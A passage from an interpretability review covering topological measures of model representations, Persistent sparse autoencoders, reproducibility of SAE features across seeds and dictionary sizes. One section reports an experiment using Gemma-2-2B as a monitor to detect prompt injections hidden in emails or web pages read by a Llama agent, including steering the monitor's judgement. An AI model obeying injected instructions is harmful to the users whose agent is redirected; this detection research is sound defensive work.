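In their fine-tuning study, Malhotra and colleagues varied the stage of training instead of the layer. They used a Wasserstein distance to measure how much the barcode changed between successive checkpoints. Like the bottleneck distance, the Wasserstein distance pairs the bars of two barcodes, but it combines the shifts across all pairs instead of taking only the largest.

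The total amount of movement did not fully explain the burst of change early in fine-tuning. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training objective, changes in $H_1$ were more concentrated in the first third of training than after the team shuffled the checkpoints. Simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre and the change in its spread, also showed the burst, but they settled sooner than the $H_1$ distance.

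The team couldn't distinguish models trained on helpful replies from those trained on harmless replies or a mixture until after the burst. With only three runs per objective, the test could easily have missed small differences during the burst, but the result doesn't support the idea that a model learns what is specific to its training data when it is changing fastest. Each checkpoint processed the same prompts, so zigzag persistence could have tracked individual loops through training.

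Hu and Ghelichi applied the zigzag method itself to TabPFN, a transformer that takes labelled table rows as context and predicts the labels of other rows without further training. They treated each row to classify as a point and followed the resulting cloud of points through all 12 layers, using four neighbours per point. They generated the data from six shapes, including circles, linked rings and a knot, so they knew the true probability of every label and could measure how far the model's confidence was from it.

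On harder tasks, the model's representation broke into more connected pieces, and they lasted for fewer layers. In the most detailed experiment, with 5,000 rows from a distorted circle, the average error in confidence had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of pieces and −0.94 with their total persistence. Hu and Ghelichi interpret short-lived pieces as a sign that the predictions are unreliable, but they don't propose using persistence to find removable layers.

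Differences in difficulty could account for much of these correlations. The 45 runs covered nine levels of difficulty, and the researchers made the data harder partly by adding noise and irrelevant columns. The number of pieces and the error both rise with difficulty, so they would correlate strongly across the runs even if they were unrelated at each level. To be useful as a warning, the measure would have to separate good predictions from bad ones among equally noisy tables. Across all six shapes, the correlation between the number of pieces and the error in confidence was 0.51.

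For the knot, the combined lifetime of the loops tended to fall as the error rate rose (correlation −0.47), whereas for the linked rings it tended to rise (0.83). Hu and Ghelichi suggest that the model simplifies or collapses its representation of the knot instead of producing more loops. The direction of the trend also depended on sample size. As the distorted circle became harder, the persistence of long-lived loops rose in samples of 300 rows ($\rho = 0.79$) and fell in samples of 5,000 ($\rho = -0.87$). A monitoring system based on loop lifetimes would therefore need calibration for each sample size and probably for each kind of data.

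### SAE features that last across tokens

A text's subject or style can stay the same for hundreds of tokens, but an ordinary SAE encodes each token separately. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first asked whether ordinary SAE features nevertheless leave a lasting trace. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the component of the model's state at token $t$ along the direction of feature $j$. They measured how much of the rise in this component remained $\tau$ tokens after the feature became active:

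$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}.$$

A value of 1 means that the whole rise remains, and 0 means that the component has returned to its average.

The activations came from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B as the models read documents from the Pile and, for comparison, artificial texts that joined sentences from different documents. The median of $R_j(\tau)$ fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in the real documents and as $\tau^{-0.87}$ to $\tau^{-0.92}$ in the artificial ones. At these rates, the median after 64 tokens is 26% of its value after one token in a real document, but 2–3% in an artificial one. Most of the long-range persistence therefore depends on the continuity of the document.

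This lasting signal improved reconstruction only slightly. When Luo and colleagues let the SAE use each feature's activation at the previous token as well as the current one, the reconstruction error fell by at most 0.89%. Activations from unrelated text gave no improvement.

### A separate timescale for each feature

A Persistent SAE builds this memory into the dictionary. The encoder still produces a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for each feature at each token, with about 20 active features per token. Each feature then updates a running state:

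$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}.$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states $h$ instead of the sparse activations $a$. Training adjusts each $\lambda_j$ along with the rest of the SAE to improve reconstruction. If feature $j$ stops activating, its state halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda_j$ tokens.

Suppose a feature activates once with strength 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its state is 0.5 at that token, 0.25 at the next and 0.125 at the one after, a half-life of one token. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the state starts at only 0.05 and takes about 13.5 tokens to halve. A larger $\lambda$ therefore makes the state last longer but respond much less to a single activation. If the activation instead stays at 1, the state with $\lambda = 0.5$ reaches 0.5 immediately, while the state with $\lambda = 0.95$ takes 14 tokens to pass 0.5, so it mostly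 reflects activations that recur.

Training produces much shorter timescales than the name "persistent" suggests. In Pythia-160M, the median $\lambda$ was 0.125. The 95th percentile was 0.445, which corresponds to a half-life of 0.86 tokens, so at least 95% of the features lose half their state within one token. Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest $\lambda$ "slow" and the lowest 50% "fast". Their examples of slow features in Gemma have $\lambda$ values from 0.77 to 0.92, or half-lives of about 3 to 8 tokens.

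Three of the five Pythia examples listed as the slowest 1% have values below 0.39, which is hard to reconcile with a 95th percentile of 0.445. The label may be wrong, or the examples may come from a different training run.

The main comparisons used three other SAEs with the same dictionary size (16,384 features) and the same amount of training data (about 500 million tokens). BatchTopK is a standard SAE that keeps the strongest activations in each batch. Matryoshka trains a small dictionary nested inside a larger one. Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for high-level information and trains them to stay similar between neighbouring tokens. The table shows the fraction of activation variance that each SAE reconstructs.

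| SAE | Pythia-160M, all entries | Gemma-2-2B, all entries | Pythia-160M, 20 largest entries | Gemma-2-2B, 20 largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.929 | 0.717 |
| Matryoshka | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.907 | 0.694 |
| Temporal | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.922 | 0.681 |
| Persistent | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.921 | 0.689 |

The running states of a Persistent SAE have about 500 non-zero entries per token, because old activations fade gradually, while the other SAEs have about 20. The last two columns give a fairer comparison by letting every decoder use only the 20 largest entries. With this limit, the Persistent SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse than BatchTopK's on both models, so the added memory didn't improve it.

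### What fast and slow features represent

Fast features mostly respond to specific strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the start of a command in code. Slow features respond to passages on a broad subject, such as cosmology, ethnic conflict or the ecology of alpine meadows. Fast features also activate relatively often at nouns, while slow features do so at punctuation and conjunctions.

Fast features scored higher than slow ones on an automated test of interpretability. A language model writes a short description of a feature, then uses the description to predict when the feature will activate. On a scale where 1 is best, fast features scored 0.93 in Pythia and 0.89 in Gemma, while slow ones scored 0.84 and 0.79. The test may underrate slow features because it evaluates activations token by token and does not account for the accumulated state.

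To test the states, Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects into one text and trained a simple classifier to identify the subject at each token. They measured its performance by AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma, the slowest 0.5% of features gave an AUC of 0.79, almost as good as the 0.83 from all the features. A random 0.5% gave 0.54. Training the features had therefore concentrated information about the subject in about 80 of them, without using subject labels.

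Part of this advantage could come from averaging, since an average over many tokens reveals a text's subject better than a single token does. Luo and colleagues checked this by adding running averages to a finished BatchTopK SAE. When each feature then learned its own $\lambda$, the slowest 0.5% gave an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55. Giving every feature a $\lambda$ of 0.9 raised the AUC to 0.91 when the classifier used the whole dictionary, higher than the Persistent SAE's. But it reduced the reconstructed variance from 0.73 to at best 0.33, and a random 1% of the features gave an AUC of only 0.64. Averaging alone is therefore enough to recover the subject, but joint training also concentrates it in a few features and preserves the reconstruction.

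The states of slow features change little from token to token, but this smoothness is less informative because the update rule guarantees some of it by multiplying every new activation by $1-\lambda$. Before this averaging, the activations of slow features were less smooth than those of the ordinary SAEs.

### Detecting an injected instruction hundreds of tokens later

Luo and colleagues ran a practical test on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They used Gemma-2-2B as a monitor to read records of a Llama-3.3-70B agent at work. The attacked cases included only failed attacks, so that the monitor couldn't succeed just by noticing a harmful action. They trained a classifier on Gemma's representation at the end of the untrusted text, then applied it without retraining to representations up to 350 tokens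 later.

Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal at the start, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the distance grew. Slow features kept more of the signal, though their memory can't be the whole reason. With $\lambda = 0.92$, roughly the highest value among the Gemma examples, less than a trillionth of a state remains after 350 tokens. Unless the useful features were far slower than those examples, they must have kept activating in response to something that persisted in Gemma itself. Luo and colleagues suggest that both memory and renewed activation contribute.

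They also intervened on the monitor by asking Gemma whether the record contained an injection, then pushing its state at the end of the question towards or away from "injection" along a direction built from 128 features. The direction from slow features changed the answer most, and did so consistently at every distance, while the directions from ordinary SAEs had small or reversed effects.

This is good evidence that the directions of those slow features affect Gemma's judgement. It doesn't show that Gemma uses the running states, which exist only inside the SAE. It also doesn't show any effect on the agent, because the intervention changed only the monitor.

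### Slow features and reproducible features

A high $\lambda$ means that a feature in one trained SAE lasts a long time within a text. It doesn't show that another SAE trained on the same model from a different random seed would contain the same feature. One run might produce a single slow feature for cosmology, and another might split the same information among slow features for telescopes, galaxies and particle physics.

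Luo and colleagues retrained the Pythia SAE from five sets of starting values for $\lambda$. The learned values had nearly the same distribution each time, with medians between 0.134 and 0.142, so the overall mix of fast and slow features doesn't depend much on where $\lambda$ starts. But two dictionaries can have identical distributions of $\lambda$ without having any directions in common.

The same limit applies to the comparison of model sizes. The median $\lambda$ rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. This suggests that larger models carry more information across tokens, but it doesn't identify any feature that the models share. To test whether slow features are reproducible, a researcher would have to train several Persistent SAEs on one model from different seeds and match their features by direction. The researcher would then check whether slow features have matches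 more often than fast ones, and whether matched features have similar values of $\lambda$.

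## Sparse autoencoder features that reappear across random seeds

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations can reconstruct them about equally well with different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other.

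### Matching two dictionaries

Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines which activations switch the feature on, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched features between seeds using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Most features had either a close counterpart or a poor one, and the cut-off fell between these two groups.

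Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M, and the two shared 42% of their features. After they trained seven more, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that more seeds would lower this share only slowly.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability. The feature paired with it, at a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short fragments inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss easily interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features the model uses.

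### Reappearance probability

The share of matched features describes a whole dictionary but doesn't score individual features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) scored individual features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2's layer-7 activations. They used TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest feature activations at each token and set the rest to zero. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with $k = 64$, and trained on a billion tokens in the same order.

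One SAE serves as the anchor. A feature in the anchor has a match in another SAE if any decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The feature's estimated reappearance probability is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs containing a match for feature } i}{95}.$$

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat p_i \ge 0.95$ and unstable if $\hat p_i \le 0.05$. A stable feature therefore has at least 91 matches out of 95, and an unstable one has at most four. Even with this many SAEs, the classification is noisy near the cutoffs. A feature whose true match probability is exactly 0.95 has only about a 48% chance of reaching 91 matches.

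The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, with 52.2% of features stable and 9.8% unstable. The same paper's comparison of layers reports 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so differences of a few percentage points between setups are weak evidence that the setups differ.

This matching rule ignores encoder directions and lets several features match the same counterpart. When Gerasimov and colleagues required one-to-one pairs instead, the set of matched features changed little (Jaccard index of 0.978).

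### What the stable and unstable features represent

Unstable features mostly responded to the surface form of words. Typical descriptions were "the substring 'wr' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or related meanings, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on a test of 100 features.

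Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether stable features matter more by removing features from the SAE's reconstruction. Stable features activate on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on only 0.18%, so removing equal numbers would favour the stable group. The researchers therefore removed four unstable features for every stable one, which by these averages removes about 1.6 times as many unstable activations as stable ones.

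Removing the unstable features still had much less effect. The reconstruction explained almost as much of the variance in GPT-2's activations as before, while removing far fewer stable features caused a clear drop. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's original activations with each incomplete reconstruction, removing stable features worsened next-token predictions considerably more than removing unstable ones.

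This is good evidence that reappearance correlates with importance here, unlike in the layer-pruning experiment, where structure lasted longest through the layers that mattered less. The test matched features on how often they activate but not on how strongly, and stable features more often have very large activations, which may explain some of the difference. The test also measured average loss on ordinary text, which a feature that affects the output only in rare situations would hardly change, even if those situations were important.

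### More training and an untrained model

Some features might be unstable because the SAEs hadn't finished training. To check, Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Longer training therefore helps, but it seems unlikely to remove the unstable group in this setup.

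Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to when features have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on reduced amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference in reconstruction, yet only 2.2% of its features met Paulo and Belrose's standard for sharing. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% did. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that these runs started from the same initial weights. If so, the low percentages came from the amount of data alone.

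As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs in the same way on the activations of a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cosine cut-offs, SAEs on the trained model had a large group of stable features, while those on the random model had almost no stable features and mostly unstable ones.

The features from the random model could still score highly on automated interpretability. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, and reappearance across seeds is a useful additional check. The control shows that training the language model produces reproducible structure in its activations, but it doesn't validate each stable feature, because some could be artefacts that every SAE run shares.

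### Different directions in the same subspace

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. For example, three SAE features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane can reconstruct every point in that plane using coefficients that are zero or positive. Three features at 60°, 180° and 300° can too, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterparts in the first set, so none of them has a match.

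To see whether something similar happens in GPT-2's SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the stable and unstable decoder directions occupy. They used the effective rank,

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions, which measure how far the directions extend along each of its main axes. If the directions spread evenly over $n$ dimensions, the effective rank is $n$. For groups of equal size, it was 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions for the unstable features, and about 80% for the stable ones.

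The main axes of the unstable features in one SAE accounted for the unstable features in another almost as well as the second SAE's own axes did. A classifier trained on one seed to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions also worked nearly as well on a new seed. Unstable features therefore occupy much the same region of activation space in each run, even though the individual directions differ.

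That region is large, with an effective rank of 59–65%, or about 450 to 500 dimensions, so the SAEs are not just representing a small set of hidden variables in different ways. Two SAEs could have overlapping regions of this size and still have little else in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace is enough to produce unstable features, using synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. In SAEs trained on these data from several seeds, the 80 generic features reappeared almost every time, while the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. The learned versions of those 20 features still spanned a subspace that recurred across seeds more than chance would predict.

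Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain the figure of 0.25. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so if four directions were spaced evenly around a plane, every direction in the plane would match at least one of them. The SAEs probably mixed in components from outside the plane or didn't cover all of it. In a region with hundreds of dimensions, different choices of direction would rarely match, so the explanation is more plausible for GPT-2 than for the toy model. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

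### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to score one dictionary takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single SAE which features are stable. They trained three TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 features and a different random seed. A feature counted as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They excluded features with a match in only one, and features that activated fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

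Their classifier used six statistics:

- how often the feature activates;
- how strongly it activates on average;
- how similar its decoder direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, which they call neighbour crowding;
- how much the reconstruction error rises when the feature is removed;
- the length of its encoder vector;
- its encoder bias, which sets how easily it activates.

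With $k = 64$ and a billion training tokens, the classifier had an AUC of 0.869. The best single statistic, neighbour crowding, gave 0.816, and activation frequency alone gave 0.610.

Features with close neighbours were more stable across seeds, contrary to what Lim and colleagues expected. They had reasoned that every SAE would have to learn any isolated direction, but that different SAEs could learn different directions in a crowded region.

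Crowding and stability both depend on cosine similarities between decoder directions, so they might be related for purely geometric reasons. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other SAE's dictionary, which preserves the angles within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the first. No feature then had a match above 0.7, so they labeled the features with the highest remaining similarities as stable, keeping the same share as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501).

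A feature in a crowded region might also match a neighbour of its true counterpart by accident. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched features activate. For stable features, the median correlation was 0.90 with the best match and at most 0.03 with the second-best. The correlation with the best match was highest in the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95, and was 0.87 in the least crowded tenth. This is strong evidence that the matches are not accidental.

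Lim and colleagues take the result as evidence against the view that an SAE merely finds some nearby direction in a shared subspace. It does count against that view for the stable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues used the subspace to explain the unstable ones, which could still be alternative descriptions of a shared region. Such a region could have a lower effective rank than the rest of the dictionary without being crowded, because directions spread over 450 dimensions can all be nearly at right angles to one another.

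A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 it had an AUROC of 0.772, but only after the researchers rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's averages and spreads. With Pythia's scaling it scored 0.414, worse than chance. The method can therefore save a lot of training, but anyone applying it to a new family of models should check it against at least a few retrained SAEs.

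### Why the stable fractions can't be compared

Lim and colleagues found that 64.2% of features were stable at $k = 64$, while Gerasimov and colleagues found 52.2% at the same $k$. The two studies define "stable" differently, so these figures don't show that Pythia's features are more reproducible than GPT-2's.

A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.75 has a match in both of two other SAEs with probability $0.75^2$, or about 56%, so it would count as stable in a three-seed study more often than not. With 95 other SAEs, its chance of having a match in at least 91 is less than one in ten million.

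| | Three SAEs | 96 SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches needed to count as stable | 2 of 2 | at least 91 of 95 |
| Chance for a feature with $p = 0.75$ | 56% | less than 0.00001% |

If Gerasimov and colleagues had used only three seeds, their expected stable share would have been the average of $p^2$ over all features. The average of $p$ is about 0.75, so the average of $p^2$ must lie between 0.56 and 0.75. The 64.2% that Lim and colleagues found falls within this range, so the difference in labelling could account for the whole gap between the studies.

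Adding seeds doesn't weaken the prediction results. When Lim and colleagues trained five SAEs from scratch, the AUROC for predictions from crowding alone rose from 0.812 with three seeds to 0.857 with all five, probably because the extra seeds made the labels more reliable.

The matching rule also has a large effect on how many features count as reappearing. For the BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues found that encoder and decoder matching gave a feature the same partner 83.5% of the time, but only 28.9% of features also passed the similarity cut-off. Paulo and Belrose's 42% on Pythia-160M also comes from a stricter rule than the decoder-only matching in the two later studies.

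Dictionary size matters as well. In the 2025 paper *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, an SAE with just 15 features had an average match rate of 93.3% across five seeds. That result is weak evidence about dictionaries with thousands of features.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so their results show which features reappear when only the initial weights change. Changing the data order too might lower all their figures, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a shared order probably makes features easier to match.

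### Making the features more consistent

The simplest way to get more reproducible features is to choose another type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. An ordinary ReLU SAE penalises the total size of the feature activations instead of fixing how many features are active. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of $k$.

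| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
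| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The most stable SAEs gave the worst reconstructions. ReLU had almost no unstable features, but with 91 active features it explained slightly less variance than TopK did with 32. Within TopK, raising $k$ improved reconstruction and lowered stability. Lim and colleagues saw the same trend, with only 3.4% of features stable at $k = 256$. Most features in that SAE never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. JumpReLU offers the best compromise in the table. With 93 active features, it matched the reconstruction of TopK with 80 and had about a third as many unstable features.

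Another approach pools features from several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder directions from a set of runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. They initialized a new SAE with these directions and trained it for about 2 million more tokens. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than a standard SAE and almost the same reconstruction quality. It did slightly better on two other benchmarks and slightly worse on another two.

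Pooling requires training several SAEs to obtain one, although a modest number was enough. Some features became less reproducible during the additional training, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction. The selection partly guarantees high stability, so stability isn't independent evidence that the pooled features are the right ones.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The share of working features that met a strict matching standard across three seeds rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also switched off about 90% of the dictionary. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

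The comparison is also weak because the SAEs without the penalty were unusually inconsistent. Fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found that 64.2% of features had matches in both other seeds on the same layer of the same model. The settings differed, so it isn't clear how much the penalty would help an SAE that was already fairly stable. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar features, but leave that comparison to future work.

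They also reported that steering the model with a feature succeeded 13.0% of the time for the penalised SAE and 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. These rates cover only features with a valid automatic description. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but 115 of the 300 from the penalised SAE didn't. If those 115 counted as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate would be 8.0%, only slightly higher than the ordinary SAE's.

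Other methods restrict the dictionary more directly:

- *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction by requiring their dot product to be 1. This raised the average similarity between features from different seeds in both ReLU and TopK SAEs.
- *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the dictionary a fixed order by training the first features to reconstruct the activation on their own, then adding more. Tests with five seeds on Pythia-70M gave the most consistently ordered features of the methods compared. In some runs, though, the early features became less consistent as training continued.
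- Archetypal SAEs tie each direction to typical examples in the training data. Their developers tested them on vision models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text activations, they couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the reconstruction loss to give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. This reduced instability but made the reconstruction substantially worse.

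### Whether consistency should be a goal

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should report feature consistency across runs as a standard measure of SAE quality. When features change from run to run, researchers must reinterpret them each time, and others can't easily replicate circuits built from them. A feature that recurs is also less likely to be an artefact of one initialisation. Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but they want a higher standard for claims about causes or safety.

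They are also more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose about what SAEs can achieve. They pair the features of two dictionaries one-to-one and average the similarities:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} |\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})|,$$

where $F$ is the dictionary size, $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are decoder directions from the two SAEs, and $\pi$ ranges over the possible pairings. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This sounds much better than Paulo and Belrose's 42% on the same model, but an average similarity isn't a share of matched features. If 60% of features had perfect counterparts and the rest had a similarity of only 0.5, the score would also be 0.80. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE.

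The features that activated least often had a mean similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that activated most often. Pairs with higher similarity also had more similar automatically generated descriptions. Frequent features are therefore the safest to treat as reproducible, although Lim and colleagues show that frequency alone is a weak predictor.

A theorem supports the claim that TopK SAEs can be consistent. If every activation is an exact combination of at most $k$ features, and no two such combinations give the same activation, then enough data determine the dictionary uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its features. The sufficient number of examples in the theorem is

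$$k\binom{F}{k}^2.$$

For the paper's small synthetic test, with $F = 16$ and $k = 3$, this number is 940,800, although 50,000 examples were enough to recover the features almost perfectly. With $F = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, the number has more than 350 digits. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle but can't be used to predict how consistent a real SAE will be.

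Studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent across seeds. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs to be the most consistent, with ordinary ReLU SAEs scoring lower. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One possible reason is that the ReLU SAEs trained by Song and colleagues had many rarely active features, which lowered their average. The ranking seems to depend on the training recipe and the measure of consistency.

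An SAE can learn features that match the true ones well but still vary between runs. In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but the score between runs was only 0.77. With spare capacity, different runs could learn different good versions of the same feature. Consistent features can also be wrong, because runs that share an objective and a dataset can all produce the same error. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds along with tests of what each feature causes. It also recommends describing an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

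Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, raise a more basic objection to matching single features. They argue that models represent many concepts, such as colour, temperature or the year, along curved surfaces called manifolds. An SAE could capture a manifold with a small group of features that are always active together and span the space containing it, or it could tile the manifold, with each feature covering one region. A manifold can be divided into regions in many ways, so two seeds could produce different features that represent the same concept equally well.

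When Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than its dimension required, and those features overlapped. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to a particular final digit and others carried information about the decade. Similarity between decoder directions was a poor guide to which features belonged together. Grouping features by whether they tended to activate together or separately worked better, and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias.

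If this account is right, a fair test of consistency would compare groups of features across seeds instead of single directions. So far, the link to seed dependence is mostly inferred from how SAEs divide up a manifold. It also doesn't fit well with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the features that failed to reappear in GPT-2 mostly responded to word fragments, not to parts of continuous concepts such as colour or time. Spelling may have its own geometry that SAEs divide differently in each run, but nobody has yet identified it.

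## Sparse autoencoder features that survive a change of dictionary size

An SAE with 500 features can only describe a layer's activations broadly, while one with 50,000 can have a separate feature for a single person or chemical element. Dictionary size is therefore somewhat like a scale, with small dictionaries at the coarse end. Training SAEs of several sizes shows whether a feature persists as the description becomes finer, which retraining at the same size with a new seed can't show.

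### Splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. It seemed to activate on every token of a base64 string. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three base64 features. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to strings that encode readable text. A dictionary of 16,384 features had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this "feature splitting".

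The split matches a difference in the model's predictions. The letter and digit features make largely the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to digits. This is probably because the tokenizer merges adjacent digits into one token, so a digit token in a base64 string is never followed by another digit token.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would find an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary would cover each cluster with fewer, less specific features. If so, a small dictionary summarises a larger one, and the exact size matters less than it might seem.

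### Absorption

Sometimes a general feature survives in a larger dictionary but stops activating in some cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They searched Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma models, for features that track a word's first letter.

One SAE with about 16,000 features had a feature that activated on most tokens starting with S. It didn't activate on "short", although the model can identify that word's first letter. A feature specific to "short" activated instead. This feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a simple classifier, about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the classifier's direction.

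Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore still using the "starts with S" direction on "short", even though the general "starts with S" feature no longer activated on that word.

The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would learn this. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, with $p$ representing "starts with S" and $c$ representing everything specific to "short". The activation for "short" is $p + c$. Two features can reconstruct it exactly with activations of 1 each, a total of 2. A single feature in the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ can also reconstruct it exactly, with an activation of about 1.41, as long as the general "starts with S" feature is inactive. The second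 solution has a lower penalty whether the SAE penalises the total activation or the number of active features.

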